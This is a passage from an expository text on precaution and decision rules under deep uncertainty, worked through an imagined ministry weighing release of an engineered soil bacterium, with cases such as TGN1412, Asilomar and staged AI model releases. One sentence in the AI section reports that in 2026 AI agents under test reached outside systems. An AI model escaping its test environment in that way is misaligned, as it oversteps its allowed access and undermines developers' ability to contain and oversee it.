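The table has no column for unknown unknowns. The economists Dominitz and Manski add one for a "residual" state, r, which stands for everything missing from the list of states that people can describe.

Each state has a weight μ, from 0 to 1, for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. A weight of 0 means the state is impossible. The weights are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so officials can take one state more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

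Dominitz and Manski take their example of a residual state from the history of American monetary policy. A 2005 study of inflation in the 1970s modelled the central bank as weighing three theories of the economy from 1960. Economists had not yet developed two of those theories in 1959, so the study started each at a probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski think both theories belonged in the residual state at the time.

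The obvious difficulty is that nobody can score an option in a state that nobody has described. Dominitz and Manski ask for something weaker. Officials state how much better the safe option would do than the risky one if something unforeseen happened, as a range with a lower bound δl and an upper bound δu. They then add up the risky option's lead over the states they can describe, multiplying each difference in score by its weight:

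Lead = sum of μ(s) × [score of risky option in s − score of safe option in s]

If the risky option's lead is at least μ(r) × δu, it remains the better choice even when the surprise is as bad for it as the range allows. The condition for precaution is that the lead is at most μ(r) × δl, in which case the safe option is better even when the surprise is as favorable to the risky option as the range allows.

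Take full release as the risky option and staged release as the safe one. Suppose the officials give the benign state a weight of 1 and the harmful state a weight of 0.1. Then:

Lead = 1 × (100 − 80) + 0.1 × (−100 − (−10)) = 20 − 9 = 11

Full release is therefore ahead by 11 on the known states. Suppose the officials believe that staged release would do at least 50 better in any surprise, because they could still stop. Staged release then wins once μ(r) reaches 0.22, since 50 × 0.22 = 11.

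Suppose the officials think the advantage could be as large as 200. Full release then stays ahead up to a weight of 0.055, because 200 × μ(r) is no more than 11. Between 0.055 and 0.22 the method does not rank the two options, because some values in the officials' range for the advantage favour full release, others favour staged release, and the officials have no grounds for choosing among them.

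Wider bounds can leave the officials with no ranking over most of the range of weights. The bacterium might have an unexpected benefit, such as protecting wheat from a disease. If the officials allow for that by setting δl at −30, no weight on the residual state can satisfy the condition for precaution, because 11 would have to be less than a negative number. For any weight above 0.055, they cannot rank precaution and full release, so the result does not favour full release either. The officials have to narrow the bounds, find another option or use another rule.

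Minimax regret is one such rule, and Dominitz and Manski extend it to the residual state by multiplying each regret by its weight. If only these two options are compared, the largest weighted regret in the known states is 9 for full release and 20 for staged release, so the rule favors full release on those states alone. With δu at 200, staged release ties with full release when μ(r) reaches 0.1, even if δl is −30. The officials now get an answer at every weight, but it depends heavily on δu, the largest advantage they are willing to imagine.

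They could not fix maximin in the same way. If the officials become certain that the bacterium is harmless, they give the harmful state a weight of 0. Every weighted score in that state is then 0, so all three options have a lowest weighted score of 0, and weighted maximin cannot rank a release against a ban. Because a state that the officials consider impossible determines the result, Dominitz and Manski leave weighted maximin out of the rest of their analysis.

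Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to put a weight on the residual state, and they plan to test whether real decision-makers find such weights useful. The figure of 0.22 is not a measurement. The method is useful because it turns "there may be surprises" into two claims that people can dispute, about how seriously to take surprises and whether the cautious option does better when they occur. The second claim is easier to defend for a bacterium that nobody can recall than for a drug that patients can stop taking.

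### Robust decision-making

All the rules so far pick from a fixed list. Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND developed, is a procedure for improving the list. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The people involved go through five steps, often more than once:

1. They agree on their goals, the options, the uncertainties, and a computer model that connects them.
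2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
4. They compare what each option gains and gives up under those conditions.
5. They design new options that cope better and run those through the futures too.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, went through this process with RAND's researchers. In 2005 it got slightly more than half its water from the local groundwater basin, about a third from imports and about 1% from recycling. It planned to use 75% more groundwater by 2025 and to recycle over six times as much wastewater. The agency was confident the plan would work in its usual climate but had not considered a different one.

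RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) gives the results. Climate scientists combined 21 models and found that winter rain and snow in the region could increase by about 10% but would more likely fall, by up to 20%. The team simulated the agency's water system, varying the weather, urban growth, the cost of imports, how water seeps into the ground and how promptly the agency finished its projects. The plan did well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter. The researchers then focused on 200 scenarios in which it became drier. They counted the plan as failing if supplying water and covering shortages would cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% more than the agency expected if all its own assumptions held.

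The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200. A statistical search showed that high costs were likely only when three things happened together: rain and snow declined a lot, climate change cut imports badly, and less water seeped naturally into the groundwater basin. This finding was more useful than a general warning about drought because the agency could watch for those conditions.

The team compared nine plans: the original, four that added measures immediately and then stayed fixed, and four that the agency would update. Under the updated plans, the agency would monitor the gap between supply and demand, and save more water and capture more storm water if the five-year average fell too low. Adding only this provision to the original plan cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Taking every extra measure immediately removed almost all the failures. Combining some early measures with later updates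 brought the number below 30.

An agency that followed maximin would probably have taken every measure at once. The simulations gave managers a reason to consider a less aggressive plan, since RAND notes that doing everything at once could use up staff time and community goodwill. The agency also expected local water to become cheaper than imported water, so many of the precautions would save money even without a drought. Few regulators of new technologies will find precautions that save money even if the feared harm never occurs.

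The plan's failure in 120 of the 200 futures does not give it a 60% chance of failing, because the team had left out every future in which the climate became wetter and nobody knew how likely the others were. The drop from 120 failures to 30 is better evidence, because both plans were tested against the same futures. But that result depends on managers noticing the decline and acting on it promptly, which is harder in an agency that has to defend its budget than in a simulation.

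Other water agencies have adopted the approach. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, the district, a much larger supplier, has tested its long-term plans against a wider range of futures since 2010.

The environment ministry would have more trouble using simulations, because nobody has a model of what stray genes would do to a field that is comparable to hydrologists' models of how water moves through a basin. Analysts could vary fertiliser prices and rainfall thousands of times and never see the harm that most worries the microbiologists. For the bacterium, a small table with a column for possible surprises may be more informative than a large simulation that omits them.

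### The worst case that someone can imagine

Critics of maximin complain that it lets whoever imagines the worst disaster determine the decision. The problem is worse because people can also imagine disasters that follow from caution. Suppose a farmers' union asks the ministry to add a state in which a war cuts off supplies of fertiliser. In that state, full release scores 100, staged release scores 80 and a ban scores −200, because the harvest fails. That becomes the ban's worst outcome, so an official who follows maximin switches to staged release. An environmental group could then switch the official back by describing how the bacteria in one valley could cause a famine, and neither group would have to show that its story is likely.

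The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to this kind of objection in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He agreed that maximin is a poor general rule and asked when it is reasonable. His answer builds on John Rawls, who used maximin to argue that people who did not know what place they would have in society would choose principles that protect the worst off. Gardiner would allow maximin when four conditions hold:

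1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The ministry's table meets the first condition but probably not the next two. Farmers care a lot about the difference between 0 and 80, and a loss of 10 in one valley is unpleasant but bearable. So Gardiner's conditions give the officials no reason to follow maximin and choose a ban. They would have a reason if the bacterium offered only slightly cheaper fertiliser and even a staged release could ruin the country's soil for a century.

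The condition that outcomes be realistic is the hardest to apply. It has to exclude both the union's war and the environmentalists' famine if they are fantasies, so officials who have admitted that they cannot estimate a probability must still decide which dangers are likely enough to count. They can do this without a figure by asking whether anyone knows a mechanism by which the danger could arise. Microbiologists, for example, know one for the spread of the bacterium's genes. But this test excludes unknown unknowns, so officials who rely on Gardiner need some other protection against surprises.

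Others doubt that any rule of this kind can guide such choices. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that certain precautionary rules conflict with a few plausible requirements of rational choice. Some defenders of precaution answered that his proofs do not apply to deep uncertainty, but *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to cover it. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single rule captures what careful people do, citing navigation, where they rely on several practices. These are good reasons not to write maximin into a statute for every uncertain danger, but they are weaker objections to an official who uses it once, in a case that meets all four conditions, and can explain why.

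*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people do so because they lack probabilities, and a good estimate would remove their reason for pessimism. Others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities, so an estimate would leave them about as cautious as before. A ministry that says it is banning the bacterium "because of the uncertainty" should be able to say what estimate would change its mind, since if none would, uncertainty is not the reason for the ban.

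### How the list can settle the answer

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Suppose the company also applies to export the bacterium to every neighbouring country, which would score 200 if the bacterium is benign and −400 if it is harmful. Even if nobody at the ministry wants to allow this, adding it to the table raises the best possible score in the benign state to 200, which increases the regret of every other option in that state.

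| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if harmful | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release with exports | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Full release | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 120 | 10 | 120 |
| Ban | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Full release now has the smallest maximum regret, so the officials have moved from staged to full release because of an option they rejected. A company that understood this could file an extravagant application to make its real one look moderate.

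Defenders of the rule can answer that regret should depend on what was available. If the ministry really could have had 200, settling for 80 is a bigger sacrifice than it seemed. That is reasonable when the extra option is a serious one, and the ministry can guard against other cases by excluding anything it would never permit before calculating regrets. Maximin does not have this problem, because an option's worst outcome does not depend on the other options.

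Leaving an option out can do as much damage. If someone had dropped staged release at an early meeting, full release and the ban would tie on regret at 100 each, and maximin would still favour the ban. Many public arguments about technology consider only full release and a ban. Looking for another option is often more useful than a long argument about which rule to use, and the last step of robust decision-making is meant for this search.

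How the states are listed can also change the result. Some people treat all states as equally likely when they have no probabilities, and in the original table this gives full release 0, staged release 35 and the ban 0. But an analyst could split the benign state into five kinds of harmless year, such as wet or dry. The harmful state would then be one of six, with a chance of about 17%, which is just low enough for full release to score highest. Splitting a state this way doesn't affect maximin or minimax regret, because repeating a column changes neither the worst score nor the largest regret. A count of failures, like the one in the Inland Empire study, does depend on the list. If the team had included wetter futures, the original plan would have failed in a smaller share of the futures tested. The finding about which three conditions make the plan fail is less sensitive to the choice of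 futures than the count is.

Officials can protect themselves by writing down the options and states before anyone scores them, and by trying more than one rule. If the rules agree, nobody needs to defend a particular one. Here maximin and minimax regret disagree because an official who follows maximin will not risk losing 10, however large the possible gain. Unless Gardiner's conditions hold, that refusal is hard to justify and staged release is the better choice.

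### Munthe's black hole challenge

Every score so far has been finite, but some people think human extinction is too bad for any finite score. If the officials replaced −100 and −10 with minus infinity, they would choose the ban under maximin, minimax regret and expected value, however small the chance of harm. If another country might still cause the catastrophe by releasing the bacterium, all three options would risk an infinite loss, and the officials could not use these rules to rank them.

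In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), the philosopher Christian Munthe asks how much time and money people should spend on research before they decide. What he calls the price of precaution includes the research itself, any risks it creates and the benefits people go without in the meantime. With ordinary dangers, making a decision eventually matters more than being surer about it, so drug regulators can set a standard of evidence and stop when a company meets it. With an existential risk there seems to be no such point, because no expense or delay is as bad as the end of everything valuable. Each risk of this kind could therefore absorb all available resources, as a black hole absorbs whatever comes near it.

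Munthe compares the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise religion in case there is a hell. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, replied that there are too many incompatible religions for the wager to favour any of them, and that religious claims have much weaker support than the dangers he writes about. He added that people who worry about existential risk are asking only for a moderate effort.

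Munthe rejects all three replies. He says the first would also undermine work on existential risk, because people can imagine as many different catastrophes as religions. He considers any minimum standard of evidence arbitrary, particularly for people who argue that a vast harm deserves attention even when its likelihood is vague. He adds that those who ask for moderation still have to justify it.

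Häggström's point about evidence is stronger than Munthe allows, because requiring a known mechanism rules out many merely imaginable catastrophes. But it provides no way to decide how much to spend on the dangers that remain, so part of the challenge is unanswered.

Munthe suggests two ways out, and illustrates one with a farm biotechnology much like the ministry's bacterium. He imagines ten options, from using it immediately to never using it, with more and more research in between. If an option in the middle is "good enough", choosing less research is irresponsible, and choosing more becomes much harder to justify. It is difficult to say what counts as good enough. It cannot simply be a compromise between the extremes, because an infinite harm at one end would pull the compromise towards spending everything. Munthe prefers an absolute standard, under which a society would not have to give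 up clean drinking water, for example, to pay for an escape to other planets. He concedes that nobody has worked out such a standard.

His other suggestion is to set limits in advance by stating when the work will end or when people may abandon it. He argues that people are reluctant to start a large project with no clear end and reluctant to stop once they have begun, so without limits they will either ignore existential risks or put too much into lesser ones. He cites no studies for this and trusts readers to think of examples. He finds this suggestion slightly more promising because the limits only have to work reasonably well, so they can be somewhat arbitrary.

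This is consistent with Munthe's objection to an arbitrary standard of evidence. Under such a standard, people disregard a danger when the evidence for it falls short, while a budget only limits the time and money they spend studying it before they decide. The ministry could give its microbiologists two years and five million euros to study how the bacterium's genes spread, if the results are worth the delay. When the time or the money runs out, the officials correct the scores in the table and choose.

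## Exploring in small, reversible steps

The environment ministry's tables mostly favoured a staged release of the nitrogen bacterium, but a company could also describe an ordinary two-year product launch as "staged". A staged release is cautious exploration only if officials can learn something from each stage and can still stop the release if the results are bad.

### The procedure

Drug regulators have a lot of practice at this, because every new medicine has to go into a human being for the first time. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), in force since 2018, is a useful model even for a bacterium. The procedure has five steps:

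1. Contain the trial. The ministry would start in a sealed greenhouse and move to a field plot far from other farms. The company can also build containment into the organism, for instance with a strain that dies without a nutrient found only in the laboratory. For drugs, the agency wants an intensive care unit within reach, and it suggests a slow infusion over a single injection because staff can stop a drip.

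2. Expose little at first. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which researchers expect the drug to do its job, and one person should receive it before anyone else in the group.

3. Decide beforehand what would stop it. In a trial on healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe but less dangerous ones in the same group. Researchers may not then repeat that dose, only try a lower one. The ministry's rule might be that the trial ends if the engineered genes turn up in two soil samples outside the plot.

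4. Wait long enough for harm to show. The agency sets no standard period, because the right one depends on how long the drug stays active and how much the researchers don't know. A company can plan for a longer review if odd results come in, but needs formal approval to shorten one.

5. Widen. The plan limits how far the dose can rise from one group to the next, and sets a ceiling on exposure. Reviewers look again at all the earlier groups each time, since a volunteer who seemed well after 48 hours may fall ill on the seventh day.

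People are most tempted to skimp on the stopping rule and the wait, because when a product is safe, these steps seem to have achieved nothing. A stopping rule is much less useful if officials write it after the first odd result, since by then the company has spent its money and has an explanation ready.

### Why an open choice has value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the method economists usually use to value keeping a choice open. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument with a tract of land that someone can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody knows what either choice will be worth in the second period until that period begins.

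For the ministry, development is a full release. Let B(1) be the second-year value of having the bacterium in the fields and B(0) the value of not having it there. Both depend on what the officials find out in between. With E standing for expected value:

Option value = E[the larger of B(0) and B(1)] − the larger of E[B(0)] and E[B(1)]

The officials learn before choosing in the first term and after choosing in the second. The difference can't be negative, because officials who learn first can always ignore what they learned and make the choice they would have made anyway.

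Suppose the bacterium is as likely to be harmful as benign, and that in the second year it would be worth 100 if benign and −60 if harmful. Keeping it out is worth 0. Officials who must choose before learning which it is will release it, for an average of 20. If they can learn first, they will release it only if it is benign, which yields 100 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 50. The difference, 30, is the option value. Waiting forgoes the bacterium's value in the first year, so in this example the officials should wait unless that value is more than 30.

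As Fisher points out, postponing a decision has value only because the person deciding learns something in the meantime. In the model, information arrives simply as time passes. That may be realistic for a forest, whose worth to visitors will become clearer whether or not anyone studies it, but it is much less realistic for a new technology. If the ministry sets the application aside for a year and commissions no research, it will probably know no more at the end and will have lost a year for nothing. Some facts about the bacterium will emerge only when somebody grows wheat with it. A small trial can reveal those facts, so it can have more option value than doing nothing, even though doing nothing looks more cautious.

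### When staging pays

The ministry can turn its earlier break-even point between full and staged release into a general formula. Let G be the gain if the bacterium is benign, L the loss if it is harmful, and p, as before, the probability of harm. Staging delays the benefits, which costs a share d of the gain. If the bacterium is harmful, the trial reveals this in time with probability q, and the officials then stop and lose nothing. Otherwise they go on to full release and suffer the whole loss. The expected values are:

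Immediate release: (1 − p)G − pL

Staged release: (1 − p)(1 − d)G − p(1 − q)L

Subtracting the first from the second leaves pqL − (1 − p)dG. Staging is better when this is above zero, so when pqL > (1 − p)dG. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)qL gives:

p/(1 − p) > dG/(qL)

The left side is the odds of harm. The right side is the cost of delay divided by the loss that the trial can be expected to prevent. Suppose delay costs a tenth of the gain and the trial has an even chance of revealing the harm. If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the right side is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and odds of 0.2 are a probability of about 17%. If the loss is ten times the gain, the threshold is about 2%. This table gives the threshold for other cases, with d at 0.1 throughout:

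| Chance that the trial reveals the harm | L = G | L = 10G | L = 100G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0 | never | never | never |

In the ministry's earlier table, staged release reduced the gain by a fifth and the loss by nine-tenths. Putting d = 0.2, q = 0.9 and L = G into the formula gives 18%, the same figure as before.

Staging is never worthwhile when q is zero, however terrible the harm might be, because a trial that cannot reveal the harm only postpones it. Companies and regulators can easily overlook this, since a long, expensive trial looks responsible whether or not it could have revealed any harm.

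q depends largely on how many cases are observed and for how long. If a drug injures one person in 1,000, a trial on six people has a 0.6% chance of including anyone it would injure. With 300 people the chance is about 26%, and with 3,000 it is about 95%. Even then, somebody has to recognise the injury and connect it with the drug. Other harms appear only at full scale. If the bacterium damages soil only after it has spread through a whole river basin, tests in separate greenhouses will not reveal the damage, however many are run.

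The formula also compares staging only with immediate release, not with refusing altogether, which is worth 0. Staging is better than refusing only when p/(1 − p) is below (1 − d)G/((1 − q)L). With d at 0.1, q at 0.5 and a loss ten times the gain, staging is the best option when p is between about 2% and 15%, and above that the ministry should refuse. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, the range is only 0.2% to 1.8%, because a trial that misses half of all disasters gives little protection against a very large one.

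Another assumption is that the trial itself does no harm. Suppose instead that by the time the trial reveals the harm, the trial has already caused a share h of the loss. The q in the first formula then becomes q(1 − h). If h is 1, the trial can cause the whole disaster and staging is useless, which is one reason some experiments are too dangerous to run.

None of this gives the officials a value for p, but they can leave it blank and debate the other quantities, which are easier to check. The company should be able to say what a two-year delay would cost it. Microbiologists can say whether a plot of a given size would show the kinds of gene transfer they know about within two seasons. For harms nobody has thought of, q is itself a guess, though the officials can improve it by looking for changes of any kind, not only those on their list.

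### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat autoimmune disease by stimulating the immune system's T cells. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks, according to the review *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010). The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of that dose.

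*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the men, describes what happened. Starting at 8 a.m., eight volunteers received infusions ten minutes apart, six of the drug and two of a placebo. Five of the six men on the drug developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. The sixth and last man to get the drug received it at 9 a.m., so the first man's symptoms could have given the staff a few minutes' warning at most. Attarwala writes that the first man was already unwell by then and that the staff carried on.

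All six men were critically ill within 16 hours. Their lungs and kidneys were failing and their blood was clotting abnormally. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days. All of them survived, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers, the NZ Herald reported.

The risk of this kind of reaction was known before the trial. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter on TeGenero's notepaper, written for the ethics committee before the trial began. The letter identified a flood of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, as a possible effect of the antibody and described the risk as low. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the short gaps between volunteers' doses. The information sheet gave only "practical reasons" for staggering the doses.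 The gaps suited the staff's timetable, and nobody had worked out how long a reaction would take to appear.

The monitoring was too slow as well. Under the trial's plan, an outside laboratory analysed blood from eight hours after the infusions, so the results were not available while the men were getting worse. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that every plan for a first human trial justify the interval between volunteers and state how long safety results take.

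The starting dose is harder to judge. It was one five-hundredth of what monkeys could tolerate, but monkeys turned out to be a poor guide to how humans would respond, and so did human blood. Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist*, explain that T cells circulating in the blood don't respond to this antibody because they first need contact with other cells in tissues. Researchers have since restored that condition in the laboratory, and at concentrations matching the 2006 dose, the cells released inflammatory cytokines at their maximum level.

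Researchers later tested the same antibody in people at 1/1,000 to 1/14 of the 2006 dose. They saw no adverse effects, and inflammatory cytokines stayed at normal levels. Blood levels of a substance made by regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system, rose as TeGenero had wanted. If the first trial had started at a thousandth of its dose and increased it slowly, it would probably have reached a useful range before a dangerous one. TeGenero did not have the later laboratory method to guide it, but not knowing which doses are dangerous is a reason to start lower.

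After the trial, the British government appointed a group of experts under the immunologist Gordon Duff, which made 22 recommendations, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006). The most relevant one here, reported in CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, was that in trials of this type one person should receive the first dose, and nobody else should get any until there has been enough time for a reaction to develop. European regulators now expect this as a rule. In the 2006 trial, everyone who received the drug reacted within about 90 minutes, so giving it to one volunteer and waiting a few hours would almost certainly have limited the harm to one man instead of six.

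Dosing one person first helps much less when the harm is slow to appear. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. In a pilot study, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and their doctors saw no sign of liver damage. In the next trial, a patient's liver failed in the thirteenth week. The doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients still developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they had transplants. Researchers later gave fialuridine to infected woodchucks, which did well for eight weeks but began to sicken in the twelfth.

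In the formula, q was close to zero for a four-week pilot and would have been much higher for a four-month one. The deaths also show that stopping a trial does not reverse it. Stopping prevents new exposure but does nothing about damage already under way, so for every trial, the ministry has to ask what damage could continue after it ended.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic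 resistance, and joining bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers seem to have kept to it.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments was narrow and short. Most molecular biology continued, and in February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the containment for each experiment to its estimated danger, on a scale from minimal to high, and to postpone a few experiments.

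The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks, as well as levels of biological containment. For riskier work, researchers had to use a weakened strain of bacteria in which no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the new DNA outside the laboratory. Breeding one took Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, far longer than anyone at Asilomar had expected. His strain needed nutrients that were not available in the human gut, and bile killed it.

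The scientists at Asilomar had no probabilities, and their ranking of dangers was largely educated guesswork. But the ranking allowed experiments that looked safe to begin while researchers tested the risks of the more worrying ones. In one test, scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the DNA was much less infectious in this form than the virus itself. Others found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in people. The NIH loosened its rules in 1978 and several times afterwards. By the early 1980s, when bacteria were already making human insulin, most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

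Some of the scientists later thought they had overreacted. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, became one of the moratorium's sharpest critics. The lack of any known disaster doesn't show whether they were right, because it could mean either that the work was always safe or that the precautions prevented an accident. The loss from delay (d) is easier to judge. Most researchers were delayed by months, and some kinds of experiment by a few years. Because that loss was small and the feared loss was as large as an epidemic, staging was worthwhile even at a low probability of harm.

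Biologists could contain their work because it took place in a few laboratories, most of which depended on public grants. The 1976 guidelines did not bind private companies, and the organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons off the agenda. The weakened bacteria protected against accidents but would not have stopped someone who wanted to cause harm.

The NIH also had a way to relax its rules. Regulators often find precautions harder to remove than to add, since an official who removes one will get the blame if something goes wrong. The ministry could write the conditions for relaxing its limits at the same time as the conditions for stopping. For example, if two seasons pass with no engineered genes outside the plot, the next plot can be ten times larger.

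### Releasing AI models in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it published only the smallest of four versions. It released two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards and the fears now look exaggerated, but nobody had much experience with such programs at the time.

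Each stage of OpenAI's experiment was small but not reversible, because the company published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody can recall those once other people have copied them. People who misuse a weak model may not reveal much about what others would do with a strong one, so several months with little sign of misuse of the small versions were limited evidence about the largest. Other people could also end the experiment. Two young researchers published their own copy of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released it. Once somebody else can supply the same model, holding it back has the same drawbacks as before and protects people much less.

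A more recent release avoided the problem of recall. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a limited set of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that there were about 150. Anthropic limited access because attackers as well as defenders could use the model to find flaws, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Customers used the model through Anthropic and did not get the weights, so the company could have withdrawn it.

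Anthropic began the next stage on 9 June, when it announced two versions of one new model in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards passed questions on some topics, including parts of cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. It planned to offer Mythos 5 to more trusted users later, and has since described its efforts to do so in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

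Anthropic said it had made the safeguards strict so that it could release the model quickly and safely. They sometimes caught harmless questions, but they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, which is a small drawback for the added caution. The company had limited both what people could do with the model and how many people had it, which let most users have most of the benefit straight away. The ministry could do something similar by allowing the bacterium on farms with no wild relatives nearby.

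The limited release in April gave defenders time to repair their software, so it was useful even if Anthropic learned nothing from it. It was probably less useful as a test. The first users were chosen partly because they were trustworthy, so their behavior is weak evidence of what criminals will do. Two months is also a short time to notice a harm that develops slowly, and each new model may differ enough from the last that monitoring has to start again.

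All of this assumes that the model stays where its developers put it. That assumption can fail, as it did in 2026 when AI agents under test reached outside systems. For a trial of an AI agent, h is therefore no longer zero, and the developers have to count what the agent could do during the test among the test's risks.

### How slowly to go

The British scholar David Collingridge described the main difficulty, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they can't yet see why they should. By the time its harms are plain, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, and by the time people understood the other problems, they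 had built their towns around cars.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies whose mistakes show up quickly and cost little to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. For the ministry, the province's dependence on the bacterium therefore matters as much as the bacterium's biology. If the fertiliser factories close because half the province has switched to the bacterium, officials will find it very hard to withdraw, even with a treatment that kills every cell. They could require the company to help keep one factory open until the trials are over.

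The dilemma also affects how large a trial should be. A bigger trial is more likely to reveal a harm, but it has done more damage by the time it does. The useful quantity is q(1 − h), the part of the loss that the trial can be expected to prevent if the bacterium is harmful. With some invented figures:

| Trial | Chance of revealing the harm (q) | Share of the loss already suffered (h) | q(1 − h) |
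|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| One valley | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Half the province | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

A trial in the greenhouse is very safe but reveals very little, while a trial across half the province reveals nearly everything, but too late. On these figures, the ministry should move through the greenhouse stage fairly quickly, mainly to catch fast and obvious harms, and spend most of its time in the valley. Regulators who move slowly at the start and then approve everything at once are cautious at the wrong stage.

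Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, was more worried about going too slowly. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked what he called "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they can show it will do no harm. He argued that people learn what is dangerous largely by making mistakes, so a society that permits fewer trials will discover fewer of its errors. It will also keep its existing dangers for longer, because new things are often safer than what they replace. He thought that when people can't predict which harms are coming, they do better to build the wealth and knowledge to recover from any of them than to try to prevent each one.

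His point about existing dangers should be counted in d. Officials tend to count delay as lost profit, but fertiliser is polluting streams now, and if the bacterium would reduce that pollution, each year of trials means more dead fish as well as lost profit. If this raises d from 0.1 to 0.3, with q at 0.5 and a loss ten times the gain, the threshold for staging rises from about 2% to nearly 6%.

The obvious objection to trial and error is that nobody learns from an error that kills them. The political theorist Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, said that trial and error is suitable only when there is good reason to expect the errors to be small and easy to recognise. Wildavsky's argument is convincing for a field plot, where errors are likely to meet both conditions, and against a ban that would prevent even the plot. It does not justify spreading a self-replicating organism across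 a province. If anything, it favours many small trials over one big one. Ten plots on ten kinds of soil would show the ministry more than a single plot ten times the size, although they would also give the bacterium ten places to escape from.

Wildavsky and Collingridge can both accept limiting the pace of expansion according to how long harm takes to appear. Suppose a harm appears four months after exposure. If the number of farms using the bacterium doubles every month, 16 times as many will be using it when the first farms report trouble. If the number doubles every four months, only twice as many will be. The ministry can therefore move quickly when harm would appear within days, as the harm from TGN1412 did, and should move slowly when it could take years. For gene transfer in soil, that may mean staying in the first valley for several growing seasons, even if the company has a factory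 standing idle.

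## Deciding when an experiment should not be run

Starting small protects people only if a small trial cannot do much harm. That is true of most things the environment ministry might test, but some experiments are dangerous at any size, and officials need to recognise them before anyone runs them.

### How a small step can do large harm

A gram of poison spilled in a laboratory can't increase, but a gram of bacteria that thrive outdoors can multiply into thousands of tonnes. A trial of such an organism may reveal the danger only by causing the harm, which corresponds to h = 1 in the staging formula.

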